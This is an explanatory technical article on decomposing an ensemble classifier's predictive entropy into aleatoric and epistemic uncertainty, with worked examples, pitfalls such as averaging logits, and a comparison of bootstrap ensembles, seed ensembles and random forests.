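# Splitting an Ensemble Classifier's Predictive Entropy into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty

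## What a classifier ensemble says about its own uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class. To build an ensemble, a developer trains the classifier several times, on slightly different data or from different random starting points, and keeps each version as a member. The members usually agree on easy inputs and disagree on some of the harder ones. Researchers use that pattern to split a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

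Splitting the entropy takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether the resulting numbers measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and researchers still disagree about this.

### Class probabilities and entropy

A phone app that sorts pet photos into cats and dogs might give one photo a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. If the app's classifier is a neural network, these probabilities usually come from a final step called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each raw class score and divides by the sum, making the results positive and add up to 1. Softmax doesn't ensure that the probabilities are accurate. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photos that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with a probability of 83% and the other as a stone wall with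 a probability of 88%.

Shannon entropy condenses the whole list of probabilities into one number. With K classes and probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

where a class with probability 0 adds nothing. The quantity −log₂ p measures how surprising an outcome is: 1 bit for an outcome with probability one half, 3.32 bits for one with probability one tenth. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The 90/10 photo has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, which comes to 0.47 bits, and a prediction that puts everything on one class has 0.

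The ceiling is log₂ K, so it rises with the number of classes. Two classes allow at most 1 bit, ten classes 3.32, a thousand classes almost 10. Half a bit is therefore a lot of uncertainty about cats and dogs and very little about a thousand kinds of object. (Software often uses the natural logarithm instead, which gives the answer in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats.)

Entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, so swapping the probabilities of cat and dog doesn't change it. It also doesn't show why the probability is spread out.

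### Two kinds of 50/50

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin, so the entropy is 1 bit in both cases. But they could look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head, while they couldn't look up how the coin will land.

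A single classifier's output also doesn't show why it is uncertain. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, imagine a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and that outputs 0.5 for each. It could do so because people split evenly over this drawing, or because it has had too few examples to learn that nearly everyone would call it a duck.

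They tell the cases apart by asking for a *joint* prediction of what two different people will call the same drawing. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, the first person's answer doesn't help predict the second's, and each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. If people agree on the drawing and the network merely lacks data about it, the first answer determines the second, so rabbit-rabbit and duck-duck each get one half and the mixed pairs get zero. A conventional network can't express this second pattern, because its output only lets us multiply 0.5 by 0.5, which gives one quarter for every combination. The reason for a single model's 50/50 therefore can't be recovered from its output.

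Suppose a user of the pet app uploads a photo so out of focus that it shows only a brown, furry shape. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists out-of-focus images as an example of ambiguity in the observation. It also describes ambiguity in the question, as when a picture contains several objects but the task allows only one label. Both cause aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knew exactly how labels depend on pixels could give only probabilities for the blurry photo's label. The entropy of those true label probabilities is the *true noise* for that input, and no amount of training data removes it.

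Now suppose the photo is sharp and shows a hairless cat, but the developer trained the app on very few cats. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives an extreme example, a training set with 100 dogs and one cat. A model trained on it classifies dogs well but fails on many cats. Anyone could label the hairless cat photo correctly, so the app's uncertainty comes from its lack of training data. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on more cat pictures would reduce it.

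The two cases need different remedies. Paying for more labelled examples would be a waste for the blurred photo. The developer can instead supply better features (more informative inputs), such as a photo from a sharper camera, a second shot, or a recording of the animal, or accept that the app will get some of these cases wrong. For the hairless cat, the developer should collect and label more photos of that kind, and until then the app can pass such cases to a person. Human review helps much less with the blurred photo because the reviewer sees the same blur.

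The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful when a system can refuse to answer, delay, or get more information, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that many real decisions allow this. They are replying to a fair objection, which they report is common among Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by ordinary probability. The objection is that if the app must answer now and no one can look anything up, the source of a 50/50 prediction may not matter at all.

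Aleatoric uncertainty is also irreducible only for a given set of inputs and a given kind of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the classifier sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees two. Adding the second feature lets a model learn what had looked like irreducible noise. It also tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split of predictive entropy "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

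### Many plausible models instead of one

Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit a finite set of training photos about equally well. They give similar answers where the training data are dense but can give quite different ones elsewhere. A developer who trains one network keeps only one of these settings. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this amounts to treating epistemic uncertainty as zero, because one network alone doesn't show that other settings were possible.

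Bayesian statistics keeps every candidate model and assigns each a probability given the data. These probabilities form the posterior distribution. For a particular photo, each model outputs a list of class probabilities, so the posterior over models gives a distribution over these lists. This probability distribution over probability distributions is called a *second-order distribution*.

A first-order statement about a coin gives a probability, such as "heads has probability 0.5". A second-order statement gives the plausibility of each possible value of that probability. All the plausibility is at 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but it might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 for a bent coin that no one has tossed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that averaging gives 0.5 in both cases. Averaging discards the spread, which is what distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, so a method for telling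 them apart has to examine the spread before averaging.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners use an ensemble instead. Osband and colleagues describe an ensemble as a set of statistically plausible networks that together approximate the posterior, and note that limited computing power often restricts practitioners to ten or fewer. Shaker and Hüllermeier used ten decision trees in their experiments. With M members, the second-order distribution for a photo consists of only M points. This sample is small, and its quality depends on how the developer produced the members.

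Three numbers then summarise the ensemble's output for one input:

- The **total term** is the entropy of the *averaged prediction*, the mean of the members' class probabilities.
- The **aleatoric term** is the average of the members' separate entropies.
- The **epistemic term** is the total term minus the aleatoric term.

The total term averages the members' predictions and then takes the entropy, while the aleatoric term takes the entropy of each member's prediction and then averages. The difference between the two terms is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits you would learn about the label by finding out which member to believe.

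Suppose the pet app's ensemble has four members. For the blurred photo, all four give cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each. The averaged prediction is also 50/50, so the total term is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 1 bit, so the aleatoric term is 1 bit and the epistemic term is 0. For the hairless cat, two members give cat a probability of 1 and the other two give dog a probability of 1. The averaged prediction is again 50/50 and the total term is 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is 1 bit. Most real photos fall between these two cases.

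The aleatoric term is computed from the members' predictions and can differ from the true noise. If four members all output 50/50 for a perfectly clear photo, the aleatoric term is 1 bit, even though the true noise is close to 0.

### From choosing data to measuring ignorance

The difference of entropies began as a tool for deciding which data to collect. Labels often cost money, so in *active learning* the system chooses which unlabelled examples an expert should label next. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, David MacKay (1992) derived three Bayesian measures of how informative a candidate measurement is expected to be, each for a different target of information. All three assume that the family of models under consideration is correct, which MacKay acknowledges in the abstract as a weakness. The same concern applies to an ensemble, because its members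 usually all come from one family.

Nearly twenty years later, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) made the idea practical for classifiers in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The natural goal is to pick the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This reduction is hard to compute directly because there are many parameters, their entropy is hard to estimate, and the calculation requires updating the posterior for every candidate example and every label it might receive. But mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can be computed as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the parameters. That requires only the entropies of labels, which are easy to compute. The result is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

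This score is high where the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can happen only if the models disagree. The method is therefore called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Houlsby and colleagues connect it to an older method, query by committee, in which sampled models vote and the expert labels the example with the most evenly split vote. BALD with a sample of models uses probabilities instead of votes, which is very nearly the calculation used for ensembles today.

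Subtracting the second entropy was meant to stop the learner from requesting too many labels for noisy points. One of the artificial test sets had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Selection by total entropy did badly there, because noisy points look uncertain however many of them an expert labels. On noise-free data the two scores coincide. Houlsby and colleagues wrote that BALD distinguishes "between observation and model uncertainty", so the later interpretation has some basis in their work, but they judged the score by how few labels it needed to train a good classifier.

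Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, applied BALD to deep image classifiers, again to choose images for labelling. They got varied models by switching off random parts of one network at each pass, which takes less computation than training several networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, BALD needed 335 labelled images to reach 5% error, against 835 for random choice. Total entropy needed 355, so subtracting the noise saved only 20 images. That is about what one would expect if most of the digits are clear enough that there is little noise to subtract.

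Treating total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part became common in the same years. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace this approach to work by Yarin Gal in 2016 and to the 2017 paper on image data. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, measured the total and the aleatoric part and called the difference epistemic. They showed that this difference also follows from MacKay's framework for choosing data. They also used the two parts to let an engineer training a control system weigh the risk from a poor model separately from the risk from a noisy environment.

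Their evidence came from regression, where the output is a number, and from Bayesian networks rather than classifier ensembles. In one toy problem, the noise varied across inputs and some regions had few data points. Epistemic uncertainty was correctly highest in those regions, but total uncertainty did not single them out. When they used the scores to choose new data, epistemic uncertainty clearly beat total uncertainty on two of three problems and roughly tied on the third. Shaker and Hüllermeier later computed the same three quantities for classification with ensembles of trees.

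In its older use, choosing the next photo to label, the score only has to rank the candidates sensibly. Doubling every score would lead to the same choice. In its newer use, measuring in bits how much of a prediction's uncertainty further data could remove, the score also has to be the right size. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that BALD is only an estimate of that quantity and can be a poor one, even where it works well for choosing data.

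## Computing the total, aleatoric and epistemic terms

The calculation for one input starts from a table of probabilities, with a row for each of the M members and a column for each of the K classes. Write p_mk for the probability that member m gives to class k, and q_k for the average of column k, so that q_1 to q_K make up the averaged prediction. Then

TU = −Σ_k q_k log₂ q_k

AU = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p_mk

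EU = TU − AU

where Σ_k is a sum over the classes and Σ_m a sum over the members.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, give the same formulas and explain the one for the aleatoric term. Fixing a single model essentially removes the doubt about which model is right, so the entropy left in its prediction should be aleatoric. Because the right model is unknown, they average this entropy over all the models. The aleatoric term is therefore the expected noise if one of the members is right, but the formula doesn't guarantee that any of them is.

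In code, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the input through every member and record the class probabilities. Each row of the table should add up to 1.
2. Average each column to get the averaged prediction.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction. This is TU.
4. Compute the entropy of each row separately, then average the M results. This is AU.
5. Subtract AU from TU to get EU. Rounding sometimes leaves a result like −10⁻¹⁷, which is safe to set to 0. A clearly negative result means that the code has a mistake in it.

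All this takes a negligible amount of computing next to running the members themselves.

### Three inputs worked by hand

Suppose four members sort photos into cats and dogs. The table gives each member's probability for cat, and the three terms in bits.

| Input | Members' probabilities for cat | Average | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
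| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

For input C, the averaged prediction is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, with an entropy of 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.72 bits. Three members have an entropy of 0.47 bits each and the fourth has 1 bit, so AU is the mean, (3 × 0.47 + 1) / 4 = 0.60 bits. EU is the difference, 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12 bits.

Inputs A and B, like the blurred photo and the hairless cat, have the same averaged prediction and total term, and differ only in how the total splits into aleatoric and epistemic terms.

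If the fourth member had also given 0.9 for input C, TU and AU would both be 0.47 bits and EU would be 0. Moving that member to 0.5 adds 0.25 bits to TU, with slightly more than half of the increase going to AU and the rest to EU. AU rises even though the photo and the true noise in its label are unchanged, because the member's own entropy counts towards the aleatoric average.

### Mistakes that change the answer

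The easiest mistake, which many programs make, is to average the networks' logits, the raw class scores before softmax, instead of their probabilities. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the result differs from the averaged prediction in the formulas. For input C, averaging logits gives cat 0.84 instead of 0.8. TU drops to 0.64 and EU to 0.04, less than a third of the correct value. With two members at 0.99 and 0.5, EU comes out at −0.10 bits when it should be 0.28. Inputs A and B don't expose the mistake because they are symmetric and both kinds of average give 0.5, so the code should be tested on an asymmetric input like C.

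Averaging logits can make an ensemble more accurate. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares averaging methods on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions, using ensembles of two to eight models of different kinds. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every size. Averaging probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating each model before averaging its probabilities fell in between. But the classical deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, and the split requires that average. A developer could choose the label from averaged logits and compute the three terms from averaged probabilities, but TU would then describe a prediction that the app doesn't use. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the choice of average also changes the confidence and calibration of the result.

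Mixing bits and nats causes a similar error. With TU in nats and AU in bits, input A has an EU of 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, which is obviously wrong because EU cannot be negative. With TU in bits and AU in nats, the result is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which looks plausible even though the four members agree exactly and the correct EU is 0.

A class with probability 0 should add nothing to the entropy, because p log p approaches 0 as p approaches 0. But a computer that multiplies 0 by the logarithm of 0 usually returns "not a number", and the error spreads to the terms that depend on it. Skipping zero probabilities in the sum avoids the error without changing the correct value.

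Decision trees often produce zero probabilities because a tree predicts each class's share of the training examples in one leaf, the group it sorts the input into. Shaker and Hüllermeier avoid zeros by adding 1 to every class count, a step called the Laplace correction. A leaf with five cats and no dogs then gives probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7 instead of 1 and 0. This is reasonable because five examples are weak evidence for certainty, but it also raises that tree's entropy from 0 to 0.59 bits. The extra entropy counts towards AU, although it comes from a shortage of data.

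Some ensemble software returns only each member's top class. Treating those votes as probabilities sets every member's entropy to 0, so AU is always 0 and EU always equals TU. For example, four members that give cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 barely disagree, and their EU is 0.03 bits, but computing EU from their votes, which split two against two, gives 1 bit.

### Why the difference measures disagreement

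If we pick one of the M members uniformly at random and draw a label from its probabilities, TU is the label's entropy when we don't know which member we picked, and AU is its average entropy when we do. Their difference is therefore the mutual information between the label and the choice of member.

A little algebra gives a more concrete form. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q:

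KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k)

It is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who expects q when the labels really follow p, and it is 0 only if the two are identical. Written out in full, TU minus AU is

EU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p_mk − Σ_k q_k log₂ q_k

Now replace the q_k in front of the last logarithm with what it stands for, the average of p_mk over the members. Both sums then have the same weights and combine into

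EU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂(p_mk / q_k)

The epistemic term, which is the total entropy minus the members' average entropy, equals the average KL divergence of the members from the averaged prediction q, also known as the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. This identity holds only if q is a plain average of the members' probabilities, so averaging logits breaks it.

The new form also shows how much each member contributes. In input C, each of the three members at 0.9 diverges from the average by 0.053 bits, and the member at 0.5 diverges by 0.322 bits. The mean of the four divergences is 0.12 bits, as before, and the member at 0.5 accounts for two thirds of it.

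The identity holds for any set of classifiers, however they were produced. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a set of unrelated models and uses it to evaluate new models on fewer test questions. The method keeps only the questions on which existing models disagree most, then predicts a new model's full score from its answers to those. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, selecting questions by Jensen-Shannon divergence gave an average error of 1.14 percentage points. Scoring a model directly on randomly chosen questions gave an error of 3.45 points, although part of that gap comes from the prediction step.

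They also found that measuring disagreement using every available model worked worse than using a random 100, and suggest that near-duplicates had diluted the differences. Duplicates can change EU because it depends on how many members give each answer as well as on which answers occur. EU is 0.15 bits for an ensemble with one member at 0.9 and one at 0.5, but 0.12 bits for input C, which has three members at 0.9 and one at 0.5.

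### The lowest and highest possible values

EU can't be negative, because entropy is concave. With two classes, a graph of entropy against the probability of cat is an arch that rises from 0 to 1 bit in the middle and returns to 0. If a straight line joins two members' points on the arch, the height of its midpoint is the average of their entropies, AU. The height of the arch directly above that midpoint is the entropy of their average prediction, TU, and EU is the gap between the two. The arch curves downwards everywhere, so the line never rises above it. The same is true with more members and more classes. EU is 0 only if every member gives exactly the same probabilities, whether those are right or wrong.

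One upper limit comes from the number of classes. AU can't be negative either, so EU is at most TU, which is at most log₂ K. The number of members sets another limit. Each member supplies 1/M of the averaged prediction, so q_k is at least p_mk / M, and the ratio p_mk / q_k can't exceed M. No member's KL divergence can then exceed log₂ M, and neither can their average. Together, the two limits give

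0 ≤ EU ≤ log₂ min(K, M)

The second limit is easy to overlook. Five members sorting images into 1,000 classes can have a total term of almost 10 bits, but their epistemic term can never exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The formula has to assign everything beyond that to AU, however ignorant the ensemble is. (Even below the limit, a small ensemble's EU tends to be lower than a very large one's.)

EU has an upper limit because it compares each member with the average, which includes that member. Gillis and Trappenberg review an alternative with no such limit, the average KL divergence between all pairs of members. For input B, this pairwise measure is 3.25 bits, while EU is 0.92 bits. If the four members were completely certain of their predictions, the pairwise measure would be infinite and EU would be 1 bit. The pairwise measure responds more strongly to disagreement, but a single probability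 near zero can dominate it.

### Finding the class behind the disagreement

When the members nearly agree, their variances are enough to estimate EU. The derivation is simplest with natural logarithms. Write each member's probability for class k as q_k + d_mk, the average plus a deviation. The function p ln p has slope ln p + 1 and second derivative 1/p, so close to the average

p_mk ln p_mk ≈ q_k ln q_k + (ln q_k + 1) d_mk + d_mk² / (2q_k)

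Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from an average cancel out. The average of d_mk² is the variance v_k of the members' probabilities for class k. Subtracting q_k ln q_k and adding up the classes leaves

EU ≈ Σ_k v_k / (2q_k) nats

In input C, the deviations for cat are 0.1 three times and −0.3 once, so the variance is 0.03 for cat and the same for dog. The estimate is 0.03/1.6 + 0.03/0.4 = 0.094 nats, or 0.135 bits, which is fairly close to the exact value of 0.120 bits given that one member is far from the rest. The estimate is less accurate for input B because the disagreement is no longer small. It gives 0.69 bits, while the exact value is 0.92 bits.

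(The variance here divides by M. Statistical software often divides by M − 1, which for four members raises the estimate for input C to 0.180 bits. With 30 members the choice hardly matters.)

The exact EU is just as easy to compute, so the approximation is mainly useful for its separate class terms. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) treats v_k / (2q_k) as the contribution of class k to the epistemic term. With at least three classes, these contributions can distinguish doubt between two harmless diagnoses from doubt between a harmless one and a dangerous one. EU can't, because it stays the same when the class labels are swapped. With only two classes, the variances are equal, so the contributions differ only when the classes' average probabilities differ.

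The variance of a class's probability across members is low for a rare class even when the members disagree about it as much as they can, because a class with average probability q_k can have a variance of at most q_k(1 − q_k). At an average of 0.06, the limit is 0.056. Dividing the variance by 2q_k raises the limit to 0.47. EU can also be split exactly by class, with each class contributing the average of p_mk ln(p_mk / q_k) over the members. Toure and Stephens mention this split but don't adopt it because it too can shrink towards zero for rare classes.

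When there are many classes, dividing by small probabilities can make the sum of the contributions overestimate the exact EU. With K classes, the sum can reach (K − 1)/2 nats. For 100 classes that is 49.5 nats, while the exact EU can't exceed 4.6. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the sum exceeded the exact value by 17% with one Bayesian method and by 89% with another.

Toure and Stephens therefore add a check based on skewness. It compares the next term of the expansion with the one they keep, and they advise caution where the ratio exceeds 0.3. The check misses some failures, such as input B, where the estimate is a quarter too low but the ratio is exactly 0 because the input is symmetric around 0.5. Comparing the sum with the exact EU is a safer test.

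Toure and Stephens's main experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina in four grades, 0 to 3, of which grades 2 and 3 require treatment. They drew 30 samples from one Bayesian neural network instead of training separate ensemble members. The system passes the photos with the highest uncertainty scores to a doctor and decides the rest itself. Among the patients the system decided on, they measured the share of those needing treatment that it wrongly placed in grade 0 or 1. They then averaged this miss rate over every possible share of photos passed to the doctor.

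Ranking photos by the larger of the contributions from grades 2 and 3 gave an average miss rate of 0.285, compared with 0.436 for ranking by EU and 0.604 for TU. Summing the plain variances of the two grades did worst, at 0.650. The advantage over EU was smaller at the setting described as clinically relevant, where a doctor sees 20% of the photos. There, the system missed 30.2% of the remaining treatable cases when it ranked by the larger contribution, and 33.9% when it ranked by EU.

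The per-class contributions also distinguished between errors with similar EU. Grade 3 eyes had an average EU of 0.024 nats when the network classified them as healthy and 0.027 nats when it classified them as grade 2. The largest contribution came from grade 2 in the first group and from grade 0 in the second.

Two results in the appendices weaken the case for using these contributions with an ordinary ensemble. Toure and Stephens repeated the test with five networks fine-tuned from a common starting point with different random seeds. Plain EU had an average miss rate of 0.354, compared with 0.390 for the larger-contribution score. A more elaborate score did better than both, at 0.223. It combines the contributions of a safe grade and a treatable one, and counts the pair only if their probabilities tend to move in opposite directions from member to member.

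The other result comes from the original Bayesian network. Toure and Stephens merged the four grades into two groups, safe and treatable, by adding the probabilities within each group, then computed the exact EU for the two groups. The average miss rate was 0.284, almost the same as the 0.285 from the contributions. They left this score out of the main comparison, partly because it returned "not a number" when the average probability of the safe group was close to 0 or 1. If zeros in the logarithm caused that, skipping them would fix it. For a developer who already knows which classes are dangerous, merging the rest and applying the ordinary formulas is the simpler first step.

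## Training the ensemble by bootstrap, random seed or both

The formulas for TU, AU and EU work with class probabilities from any ensemble, but what EU measures depends on how the members were trained. Members can disagree only because of what varied between their training runs. If only the random seed varied, EU reflects how much a prediction depends on randomness in training. If the training data varied too, EU also reflects how much the prediction would change with a different training sample.

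### Resampling and reweighting the data

To measure how much a prediction depends on the training sample, a developer would ideally collect M new training sets and train one member on each. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron published in 1979, imitates this with a single training set. For each member, the developer draws n examples at random with replacement from the n available and trains the member on them.

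A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For large n this approaches 1/e, or 0.368. Each bootstrap copy therefore contains about 63% of the original examples. About 37% of the originals appear once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times.

Drawing an example twice has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss, the error score that training minimises. A bootstrap copy therefore amounts to giving each example a whole-number weight. A smoother version draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the n examples. In code, the developer draws n random numbers from an exponential distribution, divides each by their mean, and multiplies each example's loss by one of the results. About a tenth of the weights are below 0.1, but none is 0. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles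 for Epistemic Uncertainty*, chose this version because they expected neural networks to learn the data better if trained on every example.

The two versions are similar because the weights in both have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. For estimating an average, n examples with such weights are only about as informative as n/2 equally weighted examples. Dirichlet weights prevent rare examples from being dropped, but they still lose information.

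### What resampling costs a neural network

Neural networks trained on identical data still differ, because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) relied only on this randomness in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. By default, they trained five networks, each on the full training set with a different seed, and averaged their probabilities. They also tried bagging, which averages models trained on bootstrap samples of the training set, but it made their results worse.

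Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, had already measured the accuracy lost by bootstrapping. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a single network classified 77.1% of the test photos correctly. Four networks with different initial weights reached 80.7% together. Four networks with the same initial weights but different bootstrap copies of the training set reached 78.4%, and varying both gave 79.0%. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, with 66.5% for different initial weights and 62.1% for bootstrap copies.

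To find the cause, they trained networks on 31,500 different photos, which is 63% of the CIFAR-10 training set, without any duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the loss came from the missing photos rather than the repeated ones. Resampling also didn't increase the share of photos that at least one of the four members classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, that share was 89.9% with either method. On CIFAR-100, it was three points lower with bootstrap copies.

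The bootstrap also makes regression networks less accurate. In simulations based on eight data sets, *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports errors 3% to 38% larger for the plain bootstrap than for deep ensembles. Dirichlet weights also reduce accuracy. Jain and Bates's reweighted networks averaged 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 83% for networks trained on the unweighted data. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 classes, the figures were 51% and 55%.

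Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler methods, even after they adjusted for the share of unique examples in each bootstrap sample (*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*). They questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that this conclusion goes too far. They object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and data with little noise, and scored only predictions for one input at a time. Such scores depend on the averaged prediction and barely reflect the spread of the members, which is what EU measures. Joint predictions for several inputs, as in the rabbit-and-duck example, do depend on the spread.

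Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore scored both kinds of prediction. Their baseline ensembles already had an extra source of variety called prior functions. Each member adds the output of its own fixed, random network to its logits, so members still differ where there are few training examples. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, bootstrapping did not improve a well-tuned ensemble of this kind, and a version that dropped half the examples did worse.

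Then they changed the labels of a quarter of the training photos in five of the ten classes, so that some classes were much noisier than others. Now the ensembles that dropped 10% or 25% of the examples made clearly better joint predictions. This makes sense because where labels are noisy, a different training sample would have led to noticeably different probabilities. Resampling reproduces that variation, but changing the seed may not.

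Changing the seed produces no variety in some models. Linear regression and regularised logistic regression have a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. An ensemble that varies only the seed then consists of M identical models, so its EU is 0 even if the training set has only ten examples. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove this for linear regression. Ensembles of such models need the bootstrap or another source of variation.

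### Random forests

Bootstrap ensembles usually consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves by a series of yes-or-no tests. A random forest trains each tree on its own bootstrap sample and usually considers only a random subset of the features when choosing each test. A small change in the data can alter an early test and everything below it, so the trees differ considerably.

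Shaker and Hüllermeier treat each tree as a member and compute the three terms from the leaves. With the Laplace correction, a leaf gives class k the probability

p_k = (n_k + 1) / (n_leaf + K)

where n_k is the number of examples of class k in the leaf and n_leaf is the total number there. A leaf with three cats and no dogs gives cat (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.72 bits. If every tree sorts a photo into such a leaf, TU and AU are both 0.72 bits and EU is 0.

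As with the earlier leaf of five cats, a shortage of examples counts as noise. A leaf with 80 cats and 20 dogs has almost the same entropy, 0.73 bits, but its labels are mixed. Only more data can show the difference. A pure leaf of 30 cats has an entropy of 0.20 bits and one of 300 cats has 0.03, so AU falls as data accumulate, although it is supposed to measure uncertainty that more data can't remove. More classes make the problem worse. With ten classes, a pure leaf of three examples gives its class a probability of only 4/13, and its entropy is 3.09 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32.

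Leaving out the correction wouldn't help, because every tree would then be certain after only three examples, and even TU would be 0. A developer could instead keep a second-order distribution within each leaf. If all cat probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, adding 1 to each count gives their average, weighted by how well each explains the examples. Splitting the entropy using the full distribution gives an AU of 0.60 bits and an EU of 0.12 bits for the leaf of three cats. Most of the uncertainty is still AU, because the starting assumption makes noisy leaves as plausible as clean ones.

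Shaker and Hüllermeier tested the two terms by letting the forest abstain. They ranked the test inputs by AU or EU, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. If a score picks out likely errors, accuracy should rise as they reject more inputs. The forests had 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. The paper shows results for spect and diabetes, two small medical data sets from the public UCI repository. They trained on 70% of each set, tested on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits.

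Accuracy rose steadily as the most uncertain predictions were rejected, whether ranked by AU or EU. The paper reports very similar results on other data sets, and no large difference between the forests and a small neural network that randomly dropped connections to produce 50 varied predictions. So AU and EU are useful for deciding when to abstain, and a forest is a workable way to compute them. But the experiment can't show that AU measures noise and EU measures ignorance, since noise and ignorance both cause errors and rejecting by either score improved accuracy.

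The bootstrap can also leave too few distinct examples for a tree to fit the data well. Kim and Choi (2022), in *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization*, draw more than n examples for each copy. With n examples and r draws, the expected number of distinct examples is

n − (n − 1)ʳ / nʳ⁻¹

Five bootstrap draws from a set of five examples include 3.36 distinct examples on average, and 20 draws include 4.94. In a large set, drawing four times as many examples as the set contains, rather than the same number, raises the share included from 63% to 98%. Kim and Choi combined these larger samples with randomly placed splits in the trees. In a one-dimensional regression example, their forest's uncertainty was low near the training points and high far from them, while an ordinary random forest didn't show this pattern. Without the random splits,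 trees trained on nearly the same examples would be nearly the same.

### Why the bootstrap can approximate Bayesian uncertainty

The bootstrap involves no prior and no posterior, so it isn't obvious that the disagreement it produces should match Bayesian mutual information. Jain and Bates give conditions under which it does. They begin with the Bayesian value for a model trained on n examples and show that, in nats,

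EU = (1/2n) Σ_k σ_k² / p_k + smaller terms

Here p_k is the true probability of class k for the input, and σ_k²/n is approximately the variance of the model's probability for that class across the posterior. The formula is the earlier approximation Σ_k v_k / (2q_k) with these values substituted, and it also shows how fast the variance shrinks as n grows.

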